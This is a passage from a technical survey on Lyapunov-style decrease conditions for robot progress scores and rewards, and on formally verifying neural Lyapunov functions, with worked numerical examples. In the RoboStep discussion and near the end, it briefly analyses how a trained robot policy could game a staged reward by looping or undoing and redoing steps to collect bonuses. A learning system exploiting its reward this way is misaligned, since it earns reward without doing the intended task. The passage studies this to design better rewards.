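Let T(s) be the number of steps left from state s under the policy that reaches the goal fastest. Each step of that policy lowers T by exactly 1. If N is the largest number of steps that any start requires, V = T/N falls by 1/N per step. The score p = 1 − T/N is close to an ideal definition of progress, and it meets the control Lyapunov condition wherever the goal is reachable.

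T can count the steps left under any fixed policy that always finishes, not just the best one. It still falls by 1 with each step the robot takes under that policy, so at least one action in every state lowers it. An estimator could therefore be trained on demonstrations from a slow but reliable operator, provided the labels count the steps remaining and do not rescale every recording to run from 0 to 1. However, the guarantee covers only states from which the operator's behaviour is known, and a policy in training will visit others.

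Discounting complicates the picture, as the earlier example showed in which the best discounted policy never reaches the goal. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward built from a control Lyapunov function avoids this. They assume a known V that some controller can shrink by at least a fraction λ at every step. The cost of a step is

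ℓ = βV + ρ[V(s′) − V(s) + λV(s)]₊

so the robot pays for being far from the goal and pays again whenever V falls too slowly (the subscript + again turns negative values into zero). Let J(s) be the discounted cost-to-go of the best policy. The known controller never pays the second part, and its V shrinks geometrically, so J ≤ βV/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). Since ℓ is at least βV, it follows that ℓ ≥ (1 − γ(1 − λ))J. The cost-to-go also satisfies J(s) = ℓ + γJ(s′). Substituting the bound on ℓ gives

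J(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)J(s).

The optimal cost-to-go falls by at least the fraction λ at every step and is a Lyapunov function for the optimal policy. The proof also extends to the extra terms that engineers add in practice. However, it applies to the optimal policy, which training only approximates, and it needs a genuine control Lyapunov function to start from.

### Lyapunov functions as rewards

Researchers have used the method behind that proof to train humanoid robots to walk outdoors. In *CLF-RL* (2025), V is a weighted sum of the squared errors in the robot's position and velocity, relative to a reference motion. The reward includes a term that is largest when V is 0 and a penalty for when V fails to decrease. The program estimates the change in V by subtracting successive values. Olkin and colleagues checked their bounds numerically on two textbook systems and then trained a humanoid that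 tracked its reference gait accurately.

Rewarding a low V at every step is the same raw-score conversion that made finishing a task reduce the total reward. It does no harm here because walking has no end point, and the robot is supposed to keep V low indefinitely. A drawer task does end, so a designer who copied this reward for a progress score would again discourage the robot from finishing.

Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, used a Lyapunov function ℓ for shaping by adding ℓ(s′) − ℓ(s) to the cost of each step. In their main test, a server must choose which of several queues to serve. Jobs arrive at random, and the queues grow without limit if the server chooses badly. A standard algorithm trained to keep queues short spent about 40% of its actions serving an empty queue while another was waiting. With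 the squared queue lengths as ℓ, it soon stopped doing this. Across six queueing networks, the unshaped version was unstable every time. The shaped version, which also compressed large queue lengths before feeding them to the neural network, matched or beat a strong classical method in four of the six, though every method failed at the highest load.

They report that control Lyapunov functions often fail to help in this way, though one would expect any of them to. They tried powers of the queue lengths from 1 to 5. With power 1, ℓ changes by at most 1 per step, and in the most random networks the ordinary cost overwhelmed that change. High powers made the costs so variable that learning suffered. A power of 3 did reasonably well throughout. Their explanation is that a good ℓ should resemble the optimal cost-to-go and not vary too much, and a function can satisfy the decrease condition without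 doing either.

For progress scores, the first failure looks more likely than the second because p stays between 0 and 1. The bottle-scanning episodes described earlier have about 580 labelled frames, so a frame of ordinary work should raise p by roughly 0.0017. The better of the two estimators compared there was off by 0.033 on average, or about 19 frames of progress. Neighbouring frames tend to have similar errors, which partly cancel when the frames are compared, but very little noise would still make V rise from one frame to the next while the robot is doing fine.

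### Setbacks

Many tasks can't be done without going backwards for a while. This is a more basic objection to a decrease condition than noise, which can in principle be reduced. A robot may have to put down one object to free its gripper, or unfold a sleeve to refold it properly. In a successful attempt, V might run through 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, rising at the first step.

| Step | V | V two steps later | Average of the next two | W = 2V + next V |
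|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One-step decrease fails immediately, because 0.6 is above 0.5. Two-step decrease holds, because each value before the goal is higher than the value two steps later. This still rules out loops. If a policy returned to the same state every n steps, it would be there after 2n steps, and V at that state would have to be lower than itself.

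Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov functions for stability of discrete time nonlinear and switched systems*, proved that a function may rise locally if it falls on average every few steps. Writing V₀, V₁ and V₂ for the values now, after one step and after two, their simplest condition is

τ(V₂ − V₀) + (V₁ − V₀) < 0

for some fixed τ of at least 0. With τ = 0 this is the ordinary condition. With τ = 1 it requires V to be above the average of its next two values, which the table shows to be true at every step. At the first step the condition reads −0.2τ + 0.1 < 0, so any τ above 0.5 will do.

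They also show how to recover an ordinary Lyapunov function. In the last column of the table, for example, where τ = 1, the function W = 2V + (next V) falls at every step, from 1.6 to 0, so no rigour is lost. But W depends on where the policy goes next, which a single camera image does not show, and changing the policy changes W even if V stays the same.

The mixed condition can accept a simple V where a one-step condition would need a complicated one. In Ahmadi and Parrilo's first example, each step multiplies a number x by 2/5 if x is 9 or more, by 3/4 if it is from 7 up to 9, by 3/2 if it is from 6 up to 7, and by 1/2 if it is below 6. Starting from 8, x falls to 6, rises to 9, and then falls at every later step. The obvious measure of progress is the distance from zero, but it rises from 6 to 9 in one step and from 8 to 9 in two, so it fails both one-step and two-step decrease. It passes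 the mixed condition for any τ between 1.25 and 2.

Long and colleagues apply a more flexible version to learned policies. It requires a weighted average of V over the next M steps to be lower than V now, with weights that average at least 1 and can differ from state to state. Their main example is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it must swing away from the top to gather momentum. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for each of three trained policies, though sampling doesn't prove that it holds everywhere. In separate experiments with M up to 3, they trained a controller and V together and formally verified the result for a pendulum, a vehicle following a path and a quadrotor. The certified region for the pendulum grew from 42.9 with one-step decrease to 89.6 with M = 3 (in units of angle times speed). For the vehicle and the quadrotor,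 the gain was about 10%. Verification took longer as M rose, and they have no method for finding the smallest M that a system needs.

The choice of M matters more for a progress score than those results suggest. A policy-free version of the condition would require that, from every state, some sequence of at most M actions leads to a lower V. If M is as long as the task, any score passes, even one with deep false peaks, because the robot can complete the task and arrive at V = 0. The condition constrains the score only to the extent that M is short, so choosing M means deciding how long a legitimate setback may last.

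*Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) limits how large a setback can be as well as how long it can last. The robot plans a short stretch of motion, executes it, and plans again. If V is V₀ at the start of a stretch, it may not exceed (1 + d)V₀ during the stretch and must end at or below (1 − c)V₀. With d = 0.2 and c = 0.4, a stretch in which V rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3 meets both limits exactly. If every stretch meets them, then after k stretches V never exceeds (1 + d)(1 − c)ᵏ times its starting value. With the same d and c and a starting value of 0.5, V stays under 0.05 after five stretches.

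Nobody proves the decrease condition for a whole policy. Before each stretch, a program simulates many candidate motions and searches for one that stays within the limits. The approach therefore still works when the policy changes, but it depends on a simulator that matches reality, and the program executes the best candidate even when none stays within the limits. In simulation, it raised success at pushing a block onto a target from 31.3% to 88.5%, and at stacking three cubes from 77.0% to 86.0%. Constraining only the end of each stretch gave a similar success rate on the pushing task. Adding the limit during the stretch reduced the worst loss of progress by 19% on average. V was a hand-written error computed from the objects' true positions (with phases, in the stacking task), so the results support the condition more than any learned score.

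### Scores with stages

Another way to allow setbacks is to measure progress with more than one number. Li and colleagues give a program that repeats two instructions as long as x is positive: subtract y from x, then add 1 to y. Starting from x = 2 and y = −2, x goes 2, 4, 5, 5, 4, 2, −1, rising at first because y is negative. No linear function of x and y is a ranking function here, because none both falls on every pass and stays at or above zero while the loop runs. A pair of numbers does work. The first is 1 − y while y is 0 or less, and 0 afterwards; the second is x. On each pass, either the first number falls and x is allowed to rise, or the first number stays the same and x falls. Such a pair is called a lexicographic ranking function because pairs are compared the way a dictionary orders words.

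For a robot, the first number could be how many stages remain, and the second could be how far the current stage is from done. Finishing a stage lowers the first number, so the second can then rise without breaking the condition. The two numbers don't need a common scale, so nobody has to decide whether grasping a handle counts as 0.3 or 0.4 of the task.

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards along these lines but doesn't prove a decrease condition. A language model splits the task into steps and writes a small reward function for each. A stored index records the current step, and only that step's reward is active. From time to time, a vision-language model uses camera images to check whether the step is complete. If it is, the index goes up by one and the robot gets a single bonus. The policy receives the index as an input.

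Over 75 simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 49.0% of the time, or 58.8% when rules reading the simulator's state replaced the vision-language model. Five visual progress models that score the whole task reached at most 11.8%, and Robometer reached 4.4%. This comparison favors RoboStep, because its reward functions read exact positions from the simulator while the progress models had only images. A fairer test used the same reward functions throughout and changed only whether they were active one at a time or all at once. When the policy received the stage index as an input, success was 67.8% with one active at a time and 42.8% with all active at once. Without the index, the gap shrank, with success rates of 46.9% and 40.2%, and it reversed on one of the three benchmarks. A staged reward depends on the stage, so a policy that can't see the stage can't tell which reward applies.

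Errors in the stage index do more harm when the check accepts an incomplete step than when it rejects a completed one. When the researchers made the check wrongly reject 30% of completed steps, success fell from 94.0% to 66.0%. When it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps, success fell to 21.8%. A rejected step gets checked again later, but a false acceptance lowers the stage count while the step is still incomplete. Checking more often made this problem worse on one benchmark, where success was 12.7% with a check every 16 time steps and 31.4% with one every 128.

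Staging also makes real setbacks easier to handle. In another test, Zhang, Yi and colleagues undid completed steps by disturbing the scene. Policies recovered in 1.5% of trials when the index stayed fixed and in 76.0% when the vision-language model could move it back. The higher rate was about the same as with a perfect index, and it took no training on recovery. A lexicographic condition fails when the disturbance occurs, because the number of remaining stages goes up. It can hold again from the corrected stage onwards, which is the most one can require after a disturbance.

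Two parts of the published reward could let a robot gain reward by repeating a loop. First, the program clips large changes in local progress within a step. If the limit were 0.1, a robot could earn 0.5 by lifting a cup in five moves and lose only 0.1 when the cup fell back in one. Second, the robot gets a bonus for completing a step. During training the index only moves up, so the robot collects each bonus at most once, and the rollback test took place after training. If the index could move back during training, the robot could undo a step and complete it again for another bonus, unless the program subtracted the bonus when the step was undone.

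## How neural Lyapunov functions are trained and formally verified

A decrease condition gives a certificate only if it is proved at every state in a region. When V is a neural network, engineers usually alternate between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate V on sampled states, and the verifier searches the whole region for counterexamples. The learner adds any counterexamples to its training data and retrains V. The loop ends when the verifier proves that none remain. The founding work is *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), in which Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together and used the solver dReal as the verifier.

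### Choosing a network and penalising its errors

The form of the network can guarantee some of the conditions before training begins. Subtracting the network's output at the goal makes V zero there, whatever the weights. The form in Liu (2026), *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, also makes V positive everywhere else. With the goal at 0, it is

V(x) = B(x) · exp(N(x) − N(0))

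where N is an ordinary network and B is a simpler function that somebody has already certified close to the goal, such as a weighted sum of squares. The exponential is always positive, so V is zero only where B is. Liu also applies the tanh function to V, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, the same range as 1 − p.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces. V can be zero at the goal and positive all around it only if the goal lies at a corner where several pieces meet, because a single flat piece has no isolated lowest point in its interior. *Hyperlyve* creates that corner by fixing the first layer's offsets at zero. Whether V is positive elsewhere depends on training, and the verifier has to check it.

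Their learner minimises

V(0)² + average of φ(−V) + 1.5 × average of φ(rate of change of V)

where the averages run over the sampled states and φ(z) is a smoothed version of max(0, z). The second term penalises states where V is negative, and the third penalises states where V rises. Smoothing also gives a small penalty to states that only just pass, which pushes V towards a safety margin.

### A bump between the samples

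A one-dimensional example shows what the verifier adds. Let the state x be a number from 0 to 1, with the goal at 0, and let the closed loop halve x at every step, so that x′ = x/2. Every path converges to the goal, and V(x) = x would prove it. Suppose training has instead produced

V(x) = x + 0.5·max(0, 1 − 10|x − 0.4|).

This function is x plus a narrow bump that rises from 0 at x = 0.3 to 0.5 at x = 0.4 and returns to 0 at x = 0.5. A ReLU network with four hidden neurons can compute it exactly.

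At the samples 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, V equals x. One step later it is 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.7, so V falls at all five. But from x = 0.8 the next state is 0.4, at the top of the bump, and V rises from 0.8 to 0.9. For x between 0.6 and 1, the change in V is

V(x/2) − V(x) = −x/2 + 0.5·(1 − 5|x − 0.8|)

which is zero or positive from x = 0.75 to x = 5/6, or about 0.833. The decrease condition fails on that whole stretch, and the samples happen to lie on either side of it.

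A verifier can find the failure by calculating with whole intervals. If the state starts in the box [0.9, 1], it is between 0.45 and 0.5 after one step. Its distance from 0.4 is then at least 0.05, so the bump adds at most 0.25, and V is at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Before the step, V is at least 0.9. V therefore falls by at least 0.15 from every state in the box, not only the sampled ones.

The same calculation on [0.5, 1] is inconclusive. The next state may be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, so V could be as high as 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 after the step and as low as 0.5 before it. No single x produces both extremes, but interval arithmetic does not account for that. The remedy is to split the box in half and repeat the calculation on each half.

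| Box | V after the step, at most | V before the step, at least | Change, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1] | 0.75 | 0.9 | −0.15 | Proved |
| [0.5, 1] | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Undecided |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 | Undecided |
| [0.75, 1] | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | Undecided |
| [0.875, 1] | 0.8125 | 0.875 | −0.0625 | Proved |
| [0.75, 0.875] | 0.9375 | 0.75 | +0.1875 | Undecided |

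Verifiers also test individual points in undecided boxes. The midpoint of [0.5, 1] is 0.75, where V stays the same. That breaks the strict condition, but rounding could hide an exact tie. The midpoint of the last box is 0.8125, where V clearly rises, from 0.8125 to 0.875, so the verifier returns this state as a counterexample.

A plain penalty of max(0, V(x/2) − V(x)) was zero at all five samples, so minimizing it did not require shrinking the bump. At 0.8125 the penalty is 0.0625. Suppose the learner can change only the bump's height. V falls at 0.8125 once the height is below about 0.433, so training might stop at 0.42. But V would still rise at x = 0.8, from 0.8 to 0.82, and the loop would need another round. Yarbrough and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by moving each counterexample to the decrease condition to the worst violation nearby before training on it. Here that is x =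 0.8, where V falls only if the height is below 0.4. Any height below 0.4 makes V fall everywhere except at the goal.

### Three kinds of verifier

To check the condition, a satisfiability solver determines whether any x in the region satisfies V(x/2) ≥ V(x). *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains how to interpret the possible answers. "Unsat" means that no such x exists, so the condition is proved, while "sat" comes with a counterexample. Some solvers give only these exact answers but can't handle functions such as the cosine. dReal can handle them, but only to within a tolerance δ. Its "unsat" is still a proof, but its other answer, "δ-sat", means only that a slightly weakened version of the inequality has a solution. For example, if the bump's height were 0.3995, V would fall by 0.0005 at x = 0.8, and with a tolerance of 0.001 dReal might answer "δ-sat" even though the condition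 holds. Neither "δ-sat" nor a timeout proves or disproves the condition.

Bound propagation with branch-and-bound is the method of the table above, with better bounds. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers, uses straight-line bounds that keep x in the formula. On [0.5, 0.75], the bump's contribution after the step is 0 at the left end and 0.375 at the right end, and it never goes above the line between those two points, 1.5x − 0.75. V before the step is exactly x. The change in V is therefore at most

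x/2 + (1.5x − 0.75) − x = x − 0.75.

Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of +0.25 on the change in V over this box, which is too loose to prove that V falls. The straight-line bound proves that V falls at every point in the box except 0.75, where V stays the same. The program splits any box that remains undecided, as before, and ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, tighten the bounds further by limiting how sharply V can bend. They cap how fast their networks' output can change, and use that cap to derive bounds on the second and third derivatives. With these bounds, the value and slope of V at the middle of a box are enough to bound V over the whole box. Each box takes longer to check, but the method requires far fewer splits.

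Hyperlyve, Yarbrough and colleagues' verifier, uses the linear pieces of a ReLU network. In the example, V bends at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and V(x/2) bends at 0.6 and 0.8. Between neighbouring bends, the change in V is linear, so it is largest at one end of the interval.

| x | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in V | 0 | −0.15 | −0.7 | −0.25 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

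Seven evaluations give the exact answer: the worst violation is 0.1, at x = 0.8.

With more state variables, the pieces become many-sided regions. Hyperlyve lists them all by crossing from each region to its neighbours. It checks that V is positive by evaluating V only at the corners. It works on systems that change continuously, where the rate of change of V is V's slope multiplied by the system's rate of change. The slope is constant within a region, so only the system's equations can be nonlinear, and Hyperlyve bounds those by branch-and-bound. Given unlimited time, the method would verify every correct V and reject every incorrect one, excluding a tiny area around the goal.

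The drawback is the number of regions. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking positivity and checking decrease are both co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. In practice, their program enumerated 6.4 million regions in under 16 minutes for a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons.

### The hole around the goal

Interval bounds can never prove that V decreases on a box that touches the goal. On [0, b], with b below 0.3, V is at most b/2 after the step and at least 0 before it, so the upper bound on the change is b/2, which is positive however small b is. A box [a, b] that doesn't touch the goal passes if b is less than 2a. About 20 such boxes cover everything from 0.3 down to one millionth, but no finite number of them reaches 0.

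Better bounds don't remove the problem, because the decrease in V shrinks to zero at the goal, while rounding errors and tolerances do not. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small ball around the goal. Its radius is 0.000001 in Hyperlyve. Yarbrough and colleagues give radii of about 0.0001 for Fossil and 0.01 for LyZNet, which both use dReal, and about 0.1 for a method by Li, Zhong and colleagues that uses α,β-CROWN.

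Leaving a hole around the goal makes the certificate slightly weaker. It can prove that the state gets close to the goal and stays close, but not that it converges exactly. This hardly matters for a drawer, which an engineer would count as open within a few millimetres of the goal. Exact convergence may be impossible anyway if disturbances keep pushing the system. For a pendulum under a small oscillating torque, Wei and colleagues leave out a ball of radius 0.3 from a region where the angle runs from −π to π.

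Algebra can sometimes prove that V decreases in the gap around the goal. In the example, V(x) = x below 0.3, so V(x/2) = x/2, which is less than V(x) for every positive x in that range. Liu uses a similar argument more generally. Close to the goal, the certified function B controls how V behaves, and a single inequality between a few constants proves the decrease throughout a small ball. A solver then has to check only the states outside that ball.

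### From falling V to a region of attraction

A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which every path converges to the goal. Proving that V falls throughout a box does not make the box such a region, because a path may leave it. One of the systems on which Yarbrough and colleagues tested Hyperlyve has two variables, x and y, which change at the rates −x + xy and −y. They certify the square in which both run from −10 to 10. But a path that starts in the corner x = y = 10 leaves the square at once, and x climbs to about 8,100 before it comes back down. Nothing proved inside the square applies out there. (This system does converge from everywhere, but that takes a separate proof.)

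The usual solution is a level set, the set of all states where V is at most some number c. If V falls throughout the set, no path that starts inside can reach a higher value of V. Liu's conditions for a region of attraction therefore include a check that V is above c everywhere on the edge of the box, so V would have to rise along a path for it to leave the box.

In the bump example, V fails to decrease only at states where its value is 0.75 or more, so the states with V below 0.75 form a region of attraction. This region runs from 0 up to 0.375 and from 0.4375 up to 0.75. Every path that starts in the gap between them, at the top of the bump, also converges, but this V is not enough to prove it. Lowering the bump below 0.4 extends the region to the whole interval.

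The size of a verified region therefore depends on the quality of V as well as the behaviour of the system. On the pendulum, the regions that Wei and colleagues found fill 72% to 75% of the state space under study, compared with 29% for the method of Chang, Roohi and Gao, and 23% for a classical linear design. The three approaches also produce different controllers, so the difference is not due to V alone.

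Some researchers train V to describe the largest possible region directly. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Serry, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each state a cost that is zero only at the goal and infinite wherever the system breaks a constraint. If C(x) is the total cost of the path that starts at x, then W(x) = 1 − e^(−C(x)) is 0 at the goal, below 1 wherever the path converges without breaking a constraint, and 1 everywhere else.

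Subtracting W from 1 gives a kind of progress score, q = 1 − W = e^(−C), which is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the robot will fail. Each step removes its own cost from the total C, so q grows by a factor of e^(cost) at every step on the way to the goal. In the halving example with a cost of x², C is x² + x²/4 + x²/16 + … = 4x²/3, so q rises from 0.26 at x = 1 to 0.72 at 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.25. The score still applies to only one fixed policy. Serry and colleagues train a network to approximate W, then verify a region with α,β-CROWN or dReal, because the approximation alone proves nothing.

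For stochastic systems, the certificate gives a minimum probability of convergence. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) prove in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* that the supermartingale bound described earlier also covers convergence. If V falls on average throughout the set where V is below c, the probability that a path starting at x₀ stays in the set and converges is at least 1 − V(x₀)/c.

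They tested this on one noisy oscillator with two state variables, using a network with three layers of 10 neurons and dReal as the verifier. The learned function failed the condition close to the goal, so they used a simpler quadratic function there and multiplied the two probability bounds. If a path reaches the inner region with probability at least 0.7 and converges from there with probability at least 0.9, it converges overall with probability at least 0.63. The method assumes that the noise disappears at the goal. A robot that keeps shaking after the task is done violates that assumption, though a bound like the one Wei and colleagues use might still apply.

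### Verified sizes and run times

Yarbrough and colleagues timed the whole loop, including training. All the tools had a limit of one hour per run.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of V in Hyperlyve | Hyperlyve | Fossil | LyZNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 8, 8 | 11 s | 703 s | 318 s |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | 24, 24 | 43 s | Timed out | 251 s |
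| Two-joint arm with a neural controller | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 3,194 s | Timed out | Timed out |
| Epidemic among 5 groups | 5 | 8, 8, 8 | 10 s | 112 s | Not run |
| Epidemic among 10 groups | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 77 s | Timed out | Not run |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. The arm has four state variables and took about 40 times as long as the epidemic model, which has ten. The arm's equations of motion are more complicated, and they include a controller with four layers of 64 neurons. Its certified region is also fairly small, with each joint angle within 22.5 degrees of the goal. The comparison between tools is approximate because they use networks of different types and sizes and do not all certify the same region.

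A second experiment compared the verifiers on the same networks. Hyperlyve verified a correct V for the arm in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, another leading verifier, ran out of time. For incorrect functions from early in training, all three found a counterexample in under three seconds. The last few errors can be much harder to find. Late in training, when only one region of the arm's V still contained a violation, Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck timed out.

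Wei and colleagues report larger robots and longer times. The next table covers only the decrease check, for a V with two layers.

| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | About 989 s, in 2 of 4 trials | 4.4 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 13 s | Over 4 h | Invalid numbers |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 506 s | Over 6 h | Invalid numbers |
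| Industrial arm | 8 | 9.5 h | Over 12 h | Internal error |

The verification time for Wei and colleagues' own method grew about 38-fold from four to six state variables and 68-fold from six to eight, though the systems being verified were different machines. Nearly all of that time went into checking the decrease condition. For the industrial arm, proving that V is positive took 9 seconds. The invalid numbers from α,β-CROWN may come more from how Wei and colleagues encoded the problem than from its difficulty, since the program ran without such errors in the Hyperlyve experiments.

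All these systems have exact equations and at most ten state variables, and the networks for V are tiny compared with any model that processes camera images.

Published successes also depend on what counts as a proof. Cao and colleagues collected 105 verification problems and stated each with its exact conditions, without excluding a region around the equilibrium or allowing a numerical tolerance. Five existing methods could attempt 51 of the problems and together certified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions. Four of the other eight relied on a δ-sat answer.

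Their own system, LLM2Cert, has a language model propose V as a formula. Satisfiability solvers check the conditions, and a second language-model agent tries to prove any they can't settle, using the proof checker Lean. LLM2Cert solved 81 of the 105 problems, including 40 of the 51. Of those 81 certificates, the solvers alone could verify 59 and Lean alone could verify 64. The solvers verified the certificates for every polynomial system, in under two seconds on average, but for fewer than half of the other systems. In one case, a condition with a cosine had to hold over an unbounded space. dReal couldn't check it because it needs finite bounds, and another solver timed out, but the agent proved it in Lean on the third attempt. Some of the 105 problems require only a proof that a system avoids unsafe states. The result also does not carry over directly to a V that is already a neural network,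 because LLM2Cert's certificates are formulas.

### Certified monotone networks

Networks can also be certified as monotone, which sounds like what a progress score needs. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) calls a network monotone if its output never falls when a chosen input rises and the other inputs stay the same. For instance, a predicted house price should not fall when the floor area goes up. The paper verifies this by looking for the lowest slope the network can have with respect to that input. In a small ReLU network, the slope depends only on which neurons are active, so an optimisation program can search over the possible combinations. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the network is monotone.

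This certificate covers how the score depends on the network's inputs, not how it changes over time. Suppose it guarantees that opening a drawer further never lowers the score if the other inputs stay fixed. The score can still fall if the robot pushes the drawer shut. To show that the score rises during an attempt, one would also have to prove that the robot keeps opening the drawer and that changes in the other inputs don't cancel the gain.

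A valid Lyapunov function need not be monotone in its input either. In the halving example, V passes every check when the bump's height is reduced to 0.3. But V has a slope of −2 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.5, so it would fail Liu and colleagues' test. V still falls at every step, including steps that start in, land in or jump over that interval.

Researchers also call a system monotone if increasing its current state never decreases its next state. Road traffic, for example, may be monotone if adding cars now never leaves fewer later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to check a limited number of extreme cases instead of the whole state space, and certifies an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. That is over a thousand times as many as in any of the Lyapunov results above, but the certificates prove only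 that a system never enters an unsafe state, so a robot that stands still in a safe place would pass.

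## Applying formal verification to progress models that see through cameras

A progress model that scores camera images lacks most of what the Lyapunov proofs in the previous section relied on.

| A proof needs | For a pendulum | For a progress model with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded region of states | A range of angles and speeds | A range of images, few of which a camera could ever take |
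| A model of the dynamics | The equation of motion | No equation that leads from one image to the next |
| A goal set | Hanging still | A sentence such as "open the middle drawer" |
| A score that depends on the state alone | A formula in the angle and speed | A score that may also depend on earlier video |

The goal set is the easiest of these to supply, because an engineer can define it by how far the middle drawer is open. The other three are harder, and the size of the model is a further difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes R²VLM, a model with 7 billion parameters. It takes four video frames at a time, writes a chain of thought listing the steps of the task and which are complete, and then gives a score. For the next four frames, it also takes its earlier text as input.

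*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly competition that gives an idea of what current verification tools attempt. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. R²VLM is about 50 times larger. It is also a transformer, a type of network that is especially hard to verify. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses deliberately shallow and narrow networks with at most 76,000 parameters.

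The properties checked on these large networks are also much narrower than a Lyapunov condition. For the 138-million-parameter classifier, a verifier checks whether small changes to the pixels of one given image can change the label. The networks are much smaller in benchmarks where a condition must hold across a whole region of states. The competition's Lyapunov benchmark has 275 parameters and six inputs, and its benchmark for safety certificates has at most about 4,000 parameters and six state variables.

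### Why a box of pixels is the wrong region

Verifiers of image classifiers usually start from a photograph and let every pixel vary within a small range, which makes a box of pixel values. For a progress score, such a box includes irrelevant images and also misses relevant ones. Nearly all the images in a wide box are visual static. If a verifier found that the model gave one of them a high score, the finding would be correct, but no robot could exploit it.

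A narrow box leaves out real images, because a pixel can jump from dark to light when the edge of a drawer moves across it. One benchmark in the competition tests whether an indoor object classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves, and its boxes cover movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

The decrease condition adds a difficulty that classifiers don't have, because it compares two images. If a box contains images a and b, and the verifier lets the "before" and "after" images range freely over it, the verifier has to prove that V falls both from a to b and from b to a, which is impossible for any score. To rule out one of the two orders, the proof needs the robot's state, its action, the physics and the camera. The region therefore has to consist of physical states s, and the function to verify becomes V(s) = 1 − p(g(s)), where g(s) is the image the camera takes in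 state s. Nobody has a formula for g. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) states more generally that there is no known way to model mathematically which real images a given state can produce.

### One image, several states

Even with a perfect formula for g, a score computed from one image may be unable to satisfy the condition. Suppose a robot must move two blocks from a bin of identical blocks into a box with high sides. The camera can't see into the box, and the bin is so full that removing one or two blocks makes no visible difference.

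| Moment | What the camera shows | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty gripper | 0 |
| First block lifted | Gripper holding a block | 0.25 |
| First block in the box | Empty gripper | 0.5 |
| Second block lifted | Gripper holding a block | 0.75 |
| Second block in the box | Empty gripper | 1 |

A score that depends only on the image can take just two values here, one for a full gripper and one for an empty gripper. It must rate the full gripper higher if it is to rise when the robot lifts the first block, but lower if it is to rise when the robot puts that block in the box. No function can do both, so training cannot fix the problem. The finished task also looks exactly like the start, so both get the same score. A Lyapunov function of the physical state does exist, because the state includes the number of blocks in the box, which the camera doesn't show.

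For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' survey calls progress a latent and history-dependent task state, and many models take a stretch of video as input. A short window helps only if it reaches back to the first block. R²VLM's running text can reach back further, but the text then becomes part of the state, and the proof has to cover every text the model might have written.

That text can also fail to match what has happened. Suppose the model records each block that goes into the box but misses one being taken out. If the robot puts a block in, takes it out and puts it back, the model records two placements. The blocks are where they were after the first placement, but the score has gone from 0.5 to 1. R²VLM may also merge, split or reorder the steps in its list as the video continues. If two of four steps are complete and the model merges the remaining two, the share of completed steps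 rises from 0.5 to 0.67 even if the robot hasn't moved.

### The closest existing work

Nobody appears to have published a formal verification of a trained progress model. Researchers who apply formal verification to reinforcement learning usually verify the policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes certifying a policy after training, for properties such as avoiding collisions or completing the task. If a policy were proven to complete the task, the quality of its reward would no longer matter, but verifying a policy that acts on images raises the same camera problem. Because the proof comes after training, it also can't prevent training from exploiting the score.

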